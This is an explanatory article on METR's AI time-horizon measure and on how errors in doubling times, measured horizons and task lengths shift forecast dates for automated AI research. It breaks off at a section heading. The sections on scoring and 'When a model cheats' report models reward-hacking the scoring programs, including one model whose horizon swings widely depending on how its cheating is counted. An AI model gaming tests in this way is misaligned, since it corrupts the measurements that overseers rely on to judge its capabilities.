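# How uncertainty in AI doubling times carries into forecast dates for automated AI research

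## How errors in a growth rate become errors in a date

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Since March 2025 it has published a measure of AI ability called the time horizon. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with 50% success. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way, but with 80% success. The doubling time is how long the best time horizon takes to double. Many forecasts of when AI will automate AI research extend these numbers into the future, so errors in them shift the forecast date, though by very different amounts.

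The measurement begins with people. METR pays engineers and security specialists to complete tasks against the clock, takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks several times each. Its task suite held about 170 tasks in version 1.0 (March 2025) and holds about 230 in version 1.1 (January 2026), ranging from questions that take a second to projects of 20 hours or more. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and fitted this curve to each system's results:

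p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, σ is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on this plot, and the slope gives the doubling time, which was 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

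A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system can do an employee's day's work, because the tasks are self-contained, a program scores them, and the people who set the times knew about as much of the background as a new hire would.

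Forecasters like the measure anyway because a time horizon has no ceiling in principle and keeps its meaning for systems that nobody has built yet, whereas an ordinary benchmark stops at 100%, often within a few years. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 (2019) at 2 seconds and o3 (2025) at 110 minutes, and an exponential fits the points in between very well. A forecaster can therefore choose the length of task an AI system would have to manage before it could do research by itself, then extend the trend to find the date when it reaches that length. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees start to be worth their pay at around that point. The forum essay *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends the trend and arrives at a median of the end of 2028 for the automation of AI research. Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, takes the faster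 growth of recent years to suggest a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

### The date formula

If the doubling time stays constant, the arithmetic behind such a forecast fits on one line:

date = start + D × n, where n = log2(required horizon / starting horizon)

D is the doubling time, and n is the number of doublings between the starting horizon and the required horizon. The starting horizon is the time horizon from which the extrapolation begins, and the required horizon is the one the forecaster thinks the milestone needs.

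A slope error is an error in the doubling time, D, and it causes the same percentage error in the time remaining. If D is 20% too short, the forecast wait is also 20% too short, so the error in months is larger for more distant targets. A level error multiplies all horizons by the same factor and doesn't change D. If that factor is two, the number of doublings remaining, n, changes by exactly one, and the forecast date shifts by one doubling time, whether the target is next year or in the 2040s.

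Kwa and colleagues used o1, which had a 39-minute horizon, to illustrate the difference between an error in the doubling time and an error in the starting horizon. o1 was eight doublings short of a one-month horizon, which would take 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. Doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years.

A more recent starting point is Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, for which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a measured horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR later added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1 of the suite, so 12 hours is about the highest usable starting point. From there, a required horizon of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, and one of 20,000 hours,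 or roughly ten work-years, is 10.7 doublings away.

| Doubling time | To 167 hours | To 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 months (January 2027) | 32 months (October 2028) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 43 months (September 2029) |
| 7 months | 27 months (May 2028) | 75 months (May 2032) |

Increasing D from 3 to 7 months delays the near target by 16 months and the far one by 43. With D held at 4 months, both dates would be 4 months later if the true starting horizon was 6 hours, and 4 months earlier if it was 24. The required horizon enters the same logarithm, but forecasters' choices for it often differ by much more than a factor of two. Raising it from 167 to 20,000 hours adds 28 months at D = 4, and there is no measurement for deciding between those two values.

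Each factor of two in a level error moves the date by only one doubling time, but some level errors span many factors of two. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. For a forecaster who cares about work at the maintainers' pace, the starting horizon is therefore 5 to 18 times shorter, which delays the date by 9 to 17 months at D = 4. Requiring 80% success, where horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter, adds another 8 to 10 months, but the total delay is still bounded, unlike the delay from a slope error.

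### Combining the two errors

A small error in D and a small error in n together move the date by about n × (error in D) + D × (error in n). If the two are independent, the variances add:

Var(date) ≈ n² Var(D) + D² Var(n)

In a note on the measure's limits, written nine months after the original paper, METR said the error bars were usually about a factor of two in each direction. If that range is a 95% interval, n, the number of doublings remaining, has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Plausible values for the doubling time D are a mean of 4 months and a standard deviation of 1 month. The date for the 167-hour target then has a standard deviation of 4.3 months, and uncertainty in D accounts for 78% of the variance. For the 20,000-hour target, the standard deviation is 10.9 months and the share is 97%. With these inputs, n and D contribute equally when the target is two doublings away.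 For more distant targets, a better measurement of the trend reduces the uncertainty in the date more than a better measurement of today's best model. This calculation leaves out any doubt about the required horizon, which would add to Var(n).

The formula assumes that errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time are independent, which isn't true when both come from the same regression. A fitted line pivots around the middle of its data, so a steeper line is also higher at the right-hand end. D and n are then both smaller, and both changes make the date earlier. If the models in the fit span two years and D is 4 months, the pivot is 12 months, or three doublings, before the latest model. A slope error therefore builds up over 6.8 doublings instead of 3.8. If the true doubling time is 5 months, the 167-hour date moves 6.8 months later, instead of the 3.8 months the formula gives.

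Something similar happens if the forecaster starts from the latest model's own measured horizon. A lucky result for that model raises the starting horizon and also steepens the fitted line, because the model is the last data point.

A bootstrap accounts for the errors in level and slope together. It redraws the data at random many times, refits the line each time, and records the date at which each line crosses the required horizon. The spread of dates then reflects any correlation between level and slope. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 random perturbations of the data for each source of error they examined.

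There is a further problem with quoting a date "plus or minus" anything. A regression estimates the slope, in doublings per year, and the doubling time is its reciprocal. Take a slope of three doublings per year, give or take one. Four per year means a doubling time of 3 months, three means 4 months, and two means 6 months. The 20,000-hour target then lies 32, 43 or 64 months away: 11 months early on one side and 21 months late on the other. A symmetric error in the slope has produced a date with a long right tail. If the slope's error is wide enough to reach zero, some of the draws never arrive at all, and neither the mean date nor its variance means much. A median with percentiles still works. (Slope errors need not be symmetric in the first place. The 166-to-240-day interval around 207 days leaves more room on the fast side.)

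### Which errors reach the slope

Errors in the slope cause most of the error in the forecast date, so it matters a good deal whether a flaw in the measurements affects the slope or only the level.

Some errors affect every model alike. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI systems, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones will overstate every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in individual horizons were highly correlated between models for this reason, and they were more confident in the trend's slope than in any single model's horizon. In the discussion of the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a commenter likewise answered a critic of METR's wide intervals by arguing that the width comes largely from the task suite, so the differences between models are generally significant anyway. The method of averaging people's times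 also matters. According to METR's note on the measure's limits, using the arithmetic mean would lengthen tasks by about 25%, which would raise every horizon by about the same factor. At D = 4, that moves a date by a little over one month.

Other errors affect each model separately. When METR changed its testing software, it compared the old and new versions on identical tasks and reported the results in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Such errors change the slope of the trend line, but they average out with enough models over enough time. Suppose each horizon has an independent error of half a doubling and the true doubling time is 4 months. With eleven models spread evenly over three years, the error in the slope is about 5%. With five models within one year, which is roughly the data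 available for judging whether growth has sped up recently, the error is about 21%.

The most worrying errors are those that vary with task length. Better models get their horizons from longer tasks, so an error that grows with length looks exactly like growth over time, and adding more models doesn't remove it. Kwa and colleagues found a clear case when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues whose lengths came from annotators' estimates. The estimates were about right for issues of one to four hours but far too low for the easiest ones. Four issues rated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The measured horizons of weak models, which solve mostly easy issues, were therefore much too low. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on this set against 6.4 on METR's tasks, whereas o1 had 51 minutes against 39. The resulting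 doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

METR's suite has a possible weakness of this sort at its other end. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. In its analysis of modelling assumptions, METR adds that noise alone can distort the results, because the longest entries in a noisy list tend to be overestimates, and these probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models most. The resulting error in the growth rate is smaller when the trend is fitted over a longer span. According to METR's note on limitations, the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, which is about 13 doublings. If lengths at the top are out by a factor of two relative to those at the bottom, the growth measured across the whole span is wrong by one part in 13. Over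 a recent stretch of four doublings, the same error would make the measured growth wrong by a quarter.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a subtler version of this in the middle of the range. He refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The best models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in 2025. A trend line fitted through those years may therefore include some unusually easy doublings, which would make its doubling time too short for tasks of many hours. Estimating the size of this error would require refitting the trend.

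### Errors that past data do not contain

Even a perfectly known growth rate would not give an exact date. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift: each year costs change by the average rate plus a shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error in units of the yearly noise is

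(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ²/m term comes from the misestimated growth rate and corresponds to the slope error above. The τ term comes from future shocks, and more history does not reduce it. With five years of history, the two terms are equal five years ahead. A straight-line fit has no τ term because it treats each deviation from the line as gone by the next observation, so the variance formula for the date lacks the term too.

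It isn't obvious how far this carries over to AI. Farmer and Lafond studied 53 technologies, such as transistors, solar modules and industrial chemicals. The fastest of them, DNA sequencing, improved at less than half the rate of a time horizon that doubles every 4 months. They also found that faster-improving technologies were noisier, so AI progress may be noisier than the progress they studied.

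D itself may also change. A forecast has to assume some growth curve, and the simplest keeps D constant, but some forecasters let each doubling take less time than the one before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report of November 2026, based on internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the work. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful, and the underlying index isn't a time horizon. But if time horizon growth also sped up by a factor of two, a 4-month doubling time would become 2 months and the 43-month wait in the table would become 21.

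Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on OpenAI's real internal work are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that at 80% success they grew far more slowly from June to October. The first claim concerns an error in level and the second an error in slope. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worse on "messier" tasks, those with unclear goals or feedback, but improved on them at a similar pace. If that still holds, the gap between tests and real research delays the forecast date by a fixed amount, whereas if Naam is right, the delay grows with the distance to the target. A few months of data from one company are weak evidence for a slope, for the same reason that five models in a year are.

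METR has begun to test the question more directly. The full title of its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Designing evaluations is a fair sample of AI researchers' daily work, so the date when models reach a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks should not be treated as the date when AI research is automated.

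### Four tests of a date range

A date range is the interval of dates that a forecast publishes, with its stated probability. A range may be narrow because the data are good or because the forecast accounts for only a few sources of error. Four tests help distinguish these cases.

1. The forecaster lists the errors that the range contains. Kwa and colleagues did so for their sensitivity analysis, and added that it left out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real ones, which accounted for most of their uncertainty.

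2. The range includes the errors that somebody has already measured. At a minimum these are the published intervals on the starting horizon and on the doubling time, with the correlation between the two intact.

3. The forecaster states the conditions under which the range holds. These include the growth curve, the required horizon, the success rate, and whether progress on the task suite carries over to the work in question.

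4. Later data fall inside the range about as often as claimed. Farmer and Lafond checked this by hindcasting: they put themselves at a past date, fitted only the data available by then, and compared the forecast with what followed, more than 6,000 times. They also cite earlier findings that ranges built from a model's fit to its own past data come out too narrow. Time horizons go back only to 2019, so nobody can run thousands of such trials on them, and one miss proves little when an 80% range ought to miss one time in five. Several new models landing on the same side of a forecast are weaker evidence than they look, too, because METR measured them on the same tasks.

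## The uncertainty in one measured horizon, Claude Opus 4.6

METR's horizon estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The top of that interval is more than eleven times the bottom. At a doubling time of 4 months, starting a forecast from the top instead of the bottom moves the date of any given milestone 14 months earlier. The interval also leaves out several errors whose size METR has since tried to estimate.

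### From attempts to a fitted curve

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and fix faults unrelated to ability. The model then attempts the full suite of 228 tasks, typically eight times each, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce. A program marks each attempt pass or fail. Some attempts pass by exploiting the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and several people review these runs and correct the scores. According to METR, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

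The suite combines 66 very short tasks called SWAA, 157 longer ones called HCAST, and the five research-engineering tasks of RE-Bench. They fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, each containing one to 20 tasks. A model that can do one task in a family can probably do the others, so 16 tasks from one family provide less information than 16 unrelated tasks. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, and the whole family has a weight of four.

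The logistic curve has two unknowns, the horizon h and the steepness β. As METR explains in its note of March 2026 on modelling assumptions, the fit picks the pair that makes the observed results most probable, by maximising this sum over all tasks:

Σ w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the share of attempts that succeeded, p is the success rate the curve predicts for a task of that length, and w is the task's weight. METR fits each model separately, so GPT-5's results don't affect Opus 4.6's horizon.

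The steepness gets less attention than the horizon, but it explains much of the trouble with this model. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that relays METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, lists an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. With h at 12 hours, β is about 0.6, so the curve is shallow. It predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks, 56% on eight-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so most of the curve's fall from 50% to zero lies beyond the data.

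Because the curve is shallow, small differences in success rate also produce large differences in horizon. If Opus 4.6 did slightly better on tasks of every length, raising its success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 55%, its horizon would be about 1.4 times as long, or nearly 17 hours.

### What the bootstrap redraws

METR computes its intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear twice or more and others drop out. It then redraws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. After each round, it recalculates the weights and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

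Redrawing only the attempts would give a much narrower interval, because eight attempts at one task are far from eight independent pieces of evidence. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's measured horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. In its March note, METR calls this the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions.

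For Opus 4.6 the upper side is much wider than that. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. When a round of the bootstrap happens to omit several of the long tasks it failed, little remains to pull the curve down, and the 50% crossing drifts out to 40 or 60 hours, where there are no tasks at all. (Lee and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, both give 66 hours as the upper end, against 60.6 in the October data file. So far beyond the data, the difference hardly matters.)

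The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.5 doublings. If we ignore its lopsided shape, the number of doublings remaining, n, has a standard deviation of about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for an interval of a factor of two each way. With the doubling time again at 4 months, give or take 1, the standard deviation of the date for a 167-hour horizon rises from 4.3 to 5.2 months, and the starting horizon's share of the variance rises from 22% to 47%. For a 20,000-hour horizon, the standard deviation rises only from 10.9 to 11.3 months.

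A bootstrap resamples only the tasks METR has, so the interval applies to software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks like those in the suite. METR reports in its January 2026 note on the measure's limitations that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap too large to come from resampling software tasks.

### The shortage of long tasks

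The suite has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to Metavert, just five of its tasks take 16 hours or longer.

Adding long tasks to the test suite narrows the interval around a measured horizon. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note reports having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Later in January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval fell from over four times the estimate to 2.3 times. Most of that gain in precision was lost when Opus 4.6 arrived in February, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated.

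The table shows Opus 4.5 on both versions of the suite and later models on version 1.1. The last column converts the full width of each interval into months, assuming a doubling time of 4 months.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | Width in doublings | Width in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.0 | 4.8 h | 1.8–20.4 h | – | 3.5 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h | 49 min | 1.9 | 8 |
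| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h | 66 min | 2.0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 3.9–11.6 h | 90 min | 1.6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 3.1–12.8 h | 54 min | 2.0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h | 70 min | 3.5 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 8.5–55.1 h | 3.1 h | 2.7 | 11 |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the two models with horizons nearest the length of the longest tasks in the suite, have the widest intervals on version 1.1. Mythos Preview has the longer horizon, but its interval is narrower in proportion, probably because its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Its 50% horizon is five to six times its 80% horizon, compared with ten times for Opus 4.6, and a steeper curve limits how much the estimated 50% crossing point can vary. METR described the Mythos result only as "at least 16 hours", so a forecaster who treats 17.4 hours as a measurement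 is claiming more precision than METR does.

As of early October 2026, METR had not added a model to this series since Mythos in May. Its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured horizon.

### Choices in the fit

METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. The fit then included a penalty on β², a form of regularization, which is commonly used to keep fitted parameters from taking extreme values. The penalty was a mistake because it made every curve shallower than the data warranted. A strong model passes most of the suite, so most of its data come from tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and a flatter curve through those data reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, which shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had affected most earlier models less and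 had made the weakest look weaker, so it had also affected the fitted trend.

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial. A failure where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as much in the fit as a failure where it gives 50% (6.9 against 0.7 in the sum above). Such failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

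To demonstrate the effect, METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on tasks lasting seconds or minutes had apparently added about three hours to the 50% horizon. Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop.

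METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the same data. Some used curves with thicker tails, some capped predicted success at 99.5%, and others averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length without assuming a particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best. Figures elsewhere in the note imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. But a Weibull curve, used in survival analysis, predicted almost as well and gives about 11 hours 10 minutes, so the test doesn't settle which estimate is better. The more flexible model that Fithian fitted also predicted held-out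 data better.

The measured horizon also depends on which tasks METR counts. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so models may have seen those tasks in training. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the fall comes from RE-Bench. On one of its tasks, training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On three others, success rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%. Judging by their names, each of these tasks is its own family, so each carries full weight in the fit. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems, so METR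 thinks the scores are genuine. METR sees the drop as an illustration of how much a few tasks can affect the measured horizon.

If that is right, the bootstrap already accounts for this, because many of its rounds omit some of those tasks by chance. If the model had seen the tasks before, the lower horizon would be the correct one.

### Noise in the human times

The task lengths on the horizontal axis of the fit have errors too. METR estimated the size of these errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with measured times. About 80% of single human times fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 64. Averaging several people's times for a task reduces the error, and with three people the factor of 3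 drops to about 1.8.

Such noise can inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Suppose a suite contains many tasks that truly take 8 hours and very few that take 40. Most of the tasks wrongly listed at 16 hours will then be shorter tasks whose length somebody overestimated, and a model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. The noise also lowers the 80% horizons of nearly all models, because a 10-hour task mistakenly listed at 1 hour produces failures at a length where the model would otherwise succeed most of the time.

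METR tried two corrections. The simpler one caps every task's length at 8 hours, because several tasks in the suite probably do take at least that long. This shortens the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%, but some models' horizons still exceed 8 hours. METR takes this as evidence that the high figures are not due to wildly overestimated long tasks. The evidence is modest, because with no task longer than 8 hours, any horizon above that is an extrapolation of the curve.

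The other correction is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but anyone can add more and watch what happens. METR added random errors to the task lengths in several strengths, written λ, where λ = 1 means as much extra noise as the data already contain. At each strength it made 200 altered datasets and fitted a horizon to each. It then fitted this relation:

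horizon with added noise / measured horizon = exp(b × λ)

The real data correspond to λ = 0, and perfect data would correspond to λ = −1, where the estimated horizon is the measured horizon times exp(−b). For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average in the fitted relation. Extrapolating to λ = −1 shortens the measured horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

METR warns readers not to rely on this number. The method extends a trend into a region where no data can exist, and the trend is uncertain. The simulations that doubled the noise gave anything from no change to a 150% increase. The result also depends on the assumed size and form of the noise. METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made no substantial difference to 50% horizons.

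METR counts noise in task lengths among the errors that its published interval omits. The interval does include some of that noise, because resampling the tasks also resamples the errors in their lengths. But it doesn't include the bias from inflated lengths among the longest tasks, because every resample uses the same inflated lengths. The interval is also calculated on the assumption that the logistic curve is correct, and it did not account for the regularization mistake, which was in every refit.

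### The corrections in months

Cutting the horizon by 36% leaves 0.64 of it, so reaching the same target takes log2(1/0.64) ≈ 0.64 more doublings. At a doubling time of 4 months, that moves the forecast date 2.6 months later.

| Starting point | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Change in doublings remaining | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 5.3 h | +1.2 | 4.7 months later |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX | 5 h 20 min | +1.2 | 4.7 months later |
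| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | +0.7 | 3.0 months later |
| SIMEX, all tasks | 7 h 38 min | +0.6 | 2.6 months later |
| Lowest of the alternative curves | about 7.8 h | +0.6 | 2.5 months later |
| Tasks capped at 8 hours | 10.2–10.8 h | +0.15 to +0.23 | under 1 month later |
| Figure before the regularization fix | 14.5 h | −0.3 | 1.1 months earlier |
| Upper end of the interval | 60.6 h | −2.3 | 9.3 months earlier |

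With a doubling time of 7 months, all of these shifts would be 1.75 times as large, so the SIMEX correction would delay a date by four and a half months.

The effects in the rows can't simply be added together, because changing the curve and correcting for noise with SIMEX seem to remove much of the same distortion. The logistic curve with a common steepness already gives a shorter horizon, and SIMEX reduces it by only another 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. With SIMEX, four different curves all give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Dropping the public tasks is a more independent change. Combined with SIMEX, it gives horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes across the four curves, at the lower end of the published interval.

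The long upper side of the interval may not mean that the milestone is more likely to come early than late. Most of METR's corrections point toward a later date, and the 60-hour end comes from a part of the curve with no tasks to support it. A starting horizon of 7 or 8 hours is at least as defensible as 12.

For forecasts that require 80% success, the corrections mostly work in the opposite direction. The uncorrected 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is a tenth of its 50% horizon, which makes the forecast date 13 months later at a 4-month doubling time. After SIMEX, the 80% horizon is 1 hour 16 minutes and the 50% horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes. That is a ratio of six, which reduces the delay to about 10 months.

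### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tasks so often that its measured horizon depends heavily on how cheating is scored. According to Metavert's account of the results, the horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which moves a forecast date by at least 18 months at a 4-month doubling time. This range is wider than the full interval for Opus 4.6.

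Discarding the runs would be neutral only if the model cheated at random. It presumably cheats more on tasks it can't do honestly, so discarding those runs removes failures and lengthens the horizon. Counting every such run as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

The problem affects more than one model. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, again as Metavert relays it, found that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. These tasks are the scarcest, and the strongest models' horizons depend on them. A bootstrap resamples the existing scores, so it can't show whether reviewers missed some of the cheating.

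### The small-sample criticism

The forum essay *How to game the METR plot*, from December 2025, objects that people were drawing large conclusions from 14 tasks. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and version 1.0 of the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and the fit gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. But the longer group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the essay suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its models in cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, that decision noticeably shortened the model's horizon.

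METR's researchers largely accept the point about numbers. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of their list of the measure's weaknesses, and soon published that list as the January note. The note says the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and paying people to complete them is very expensive. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author also said the team made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

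This is a reasonable defence of the trend. Horizons grew from seconds to hours over six years, so whether GPT-2 managed half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the slope. But it doesn't justify starting a forecast from a single model's horizon, and the January note acknowledges that the size of the suite was becoming a problem. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who was blunter about recent results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

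The essay also suggests that the exponential trend may be a product of the logistic formula. It recovers much the same trend using only each model's overall accuracy and assuming the same steepness for every model. In response, a METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line, and the horizons still grew exponentially. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread roughly evenly across the logarithm of length while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and found a similar trend, with somewhat wider intervals. The trend therefore doesn't seem to come from the choice of curve.

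The exchange does show how much a horizon magnifies small differences in score. One commenter noted that Opus 4.5 had an overall score of 75%, against 70% for GPT-5 and 66% for o3, yet its horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. At a 4-month doubling time, the five-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 therefore shifts the forecast date by about 4 months. Another commenter compared Opus 4.5's success rate with the trend separately for each range of task lengths. By eye, the model looked one or two months ahead of the trend, whereas its fitted horizon put it four and a half months ahead.

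The essay's title refers to a different weakness, which is that a company could train its models on problems similar to the HCAST tasks. A published appendix describes the subject of every task, and a company might train on similar problems to raise its scores or because it cares about the same skills anyway. METR later found that most models do about equally well on private and public tasks, which is some reassurance. But that comparison tests whether models had seen the tasks themselves. It could miss training on similar problems, because a model trained heavily on cybersecurity contests would do better on private contests too.

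In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people who set the task times are an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's own peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended highly ranked universities. The January note acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, which would shorten the task times. It also says that METR ignores attempts in which the person gave up or failed, and that counting them would lengthen the times. The published interval includes neither bias. Both mostly affect the level of the measured horizon rather than its doubling time, and because they act in opposite directions, their net effect could be small.

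Newsroom America reports that METR's update of 20 November 2026 includes much longer tasks, which partly address the complaint about numbers. They give strong models tasks they can fail, which the fit for Opus 4.6 lacked. But longer tasks are also harder to time, and if most of the new lengths are again estimates, they will have the same fourfold errors.

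## METR's 2025 date for one-month tasks

A single model's horizon can be wrong by a factor of two or more, but a trend line fitted to many models depends less on any one of them. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI systems would reach a 50% horizon of one month, taking such measurement errors into account. They later revised the estimate to mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The range is fairly narrow because it includes only errors in the past trend.

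### What the date refers to

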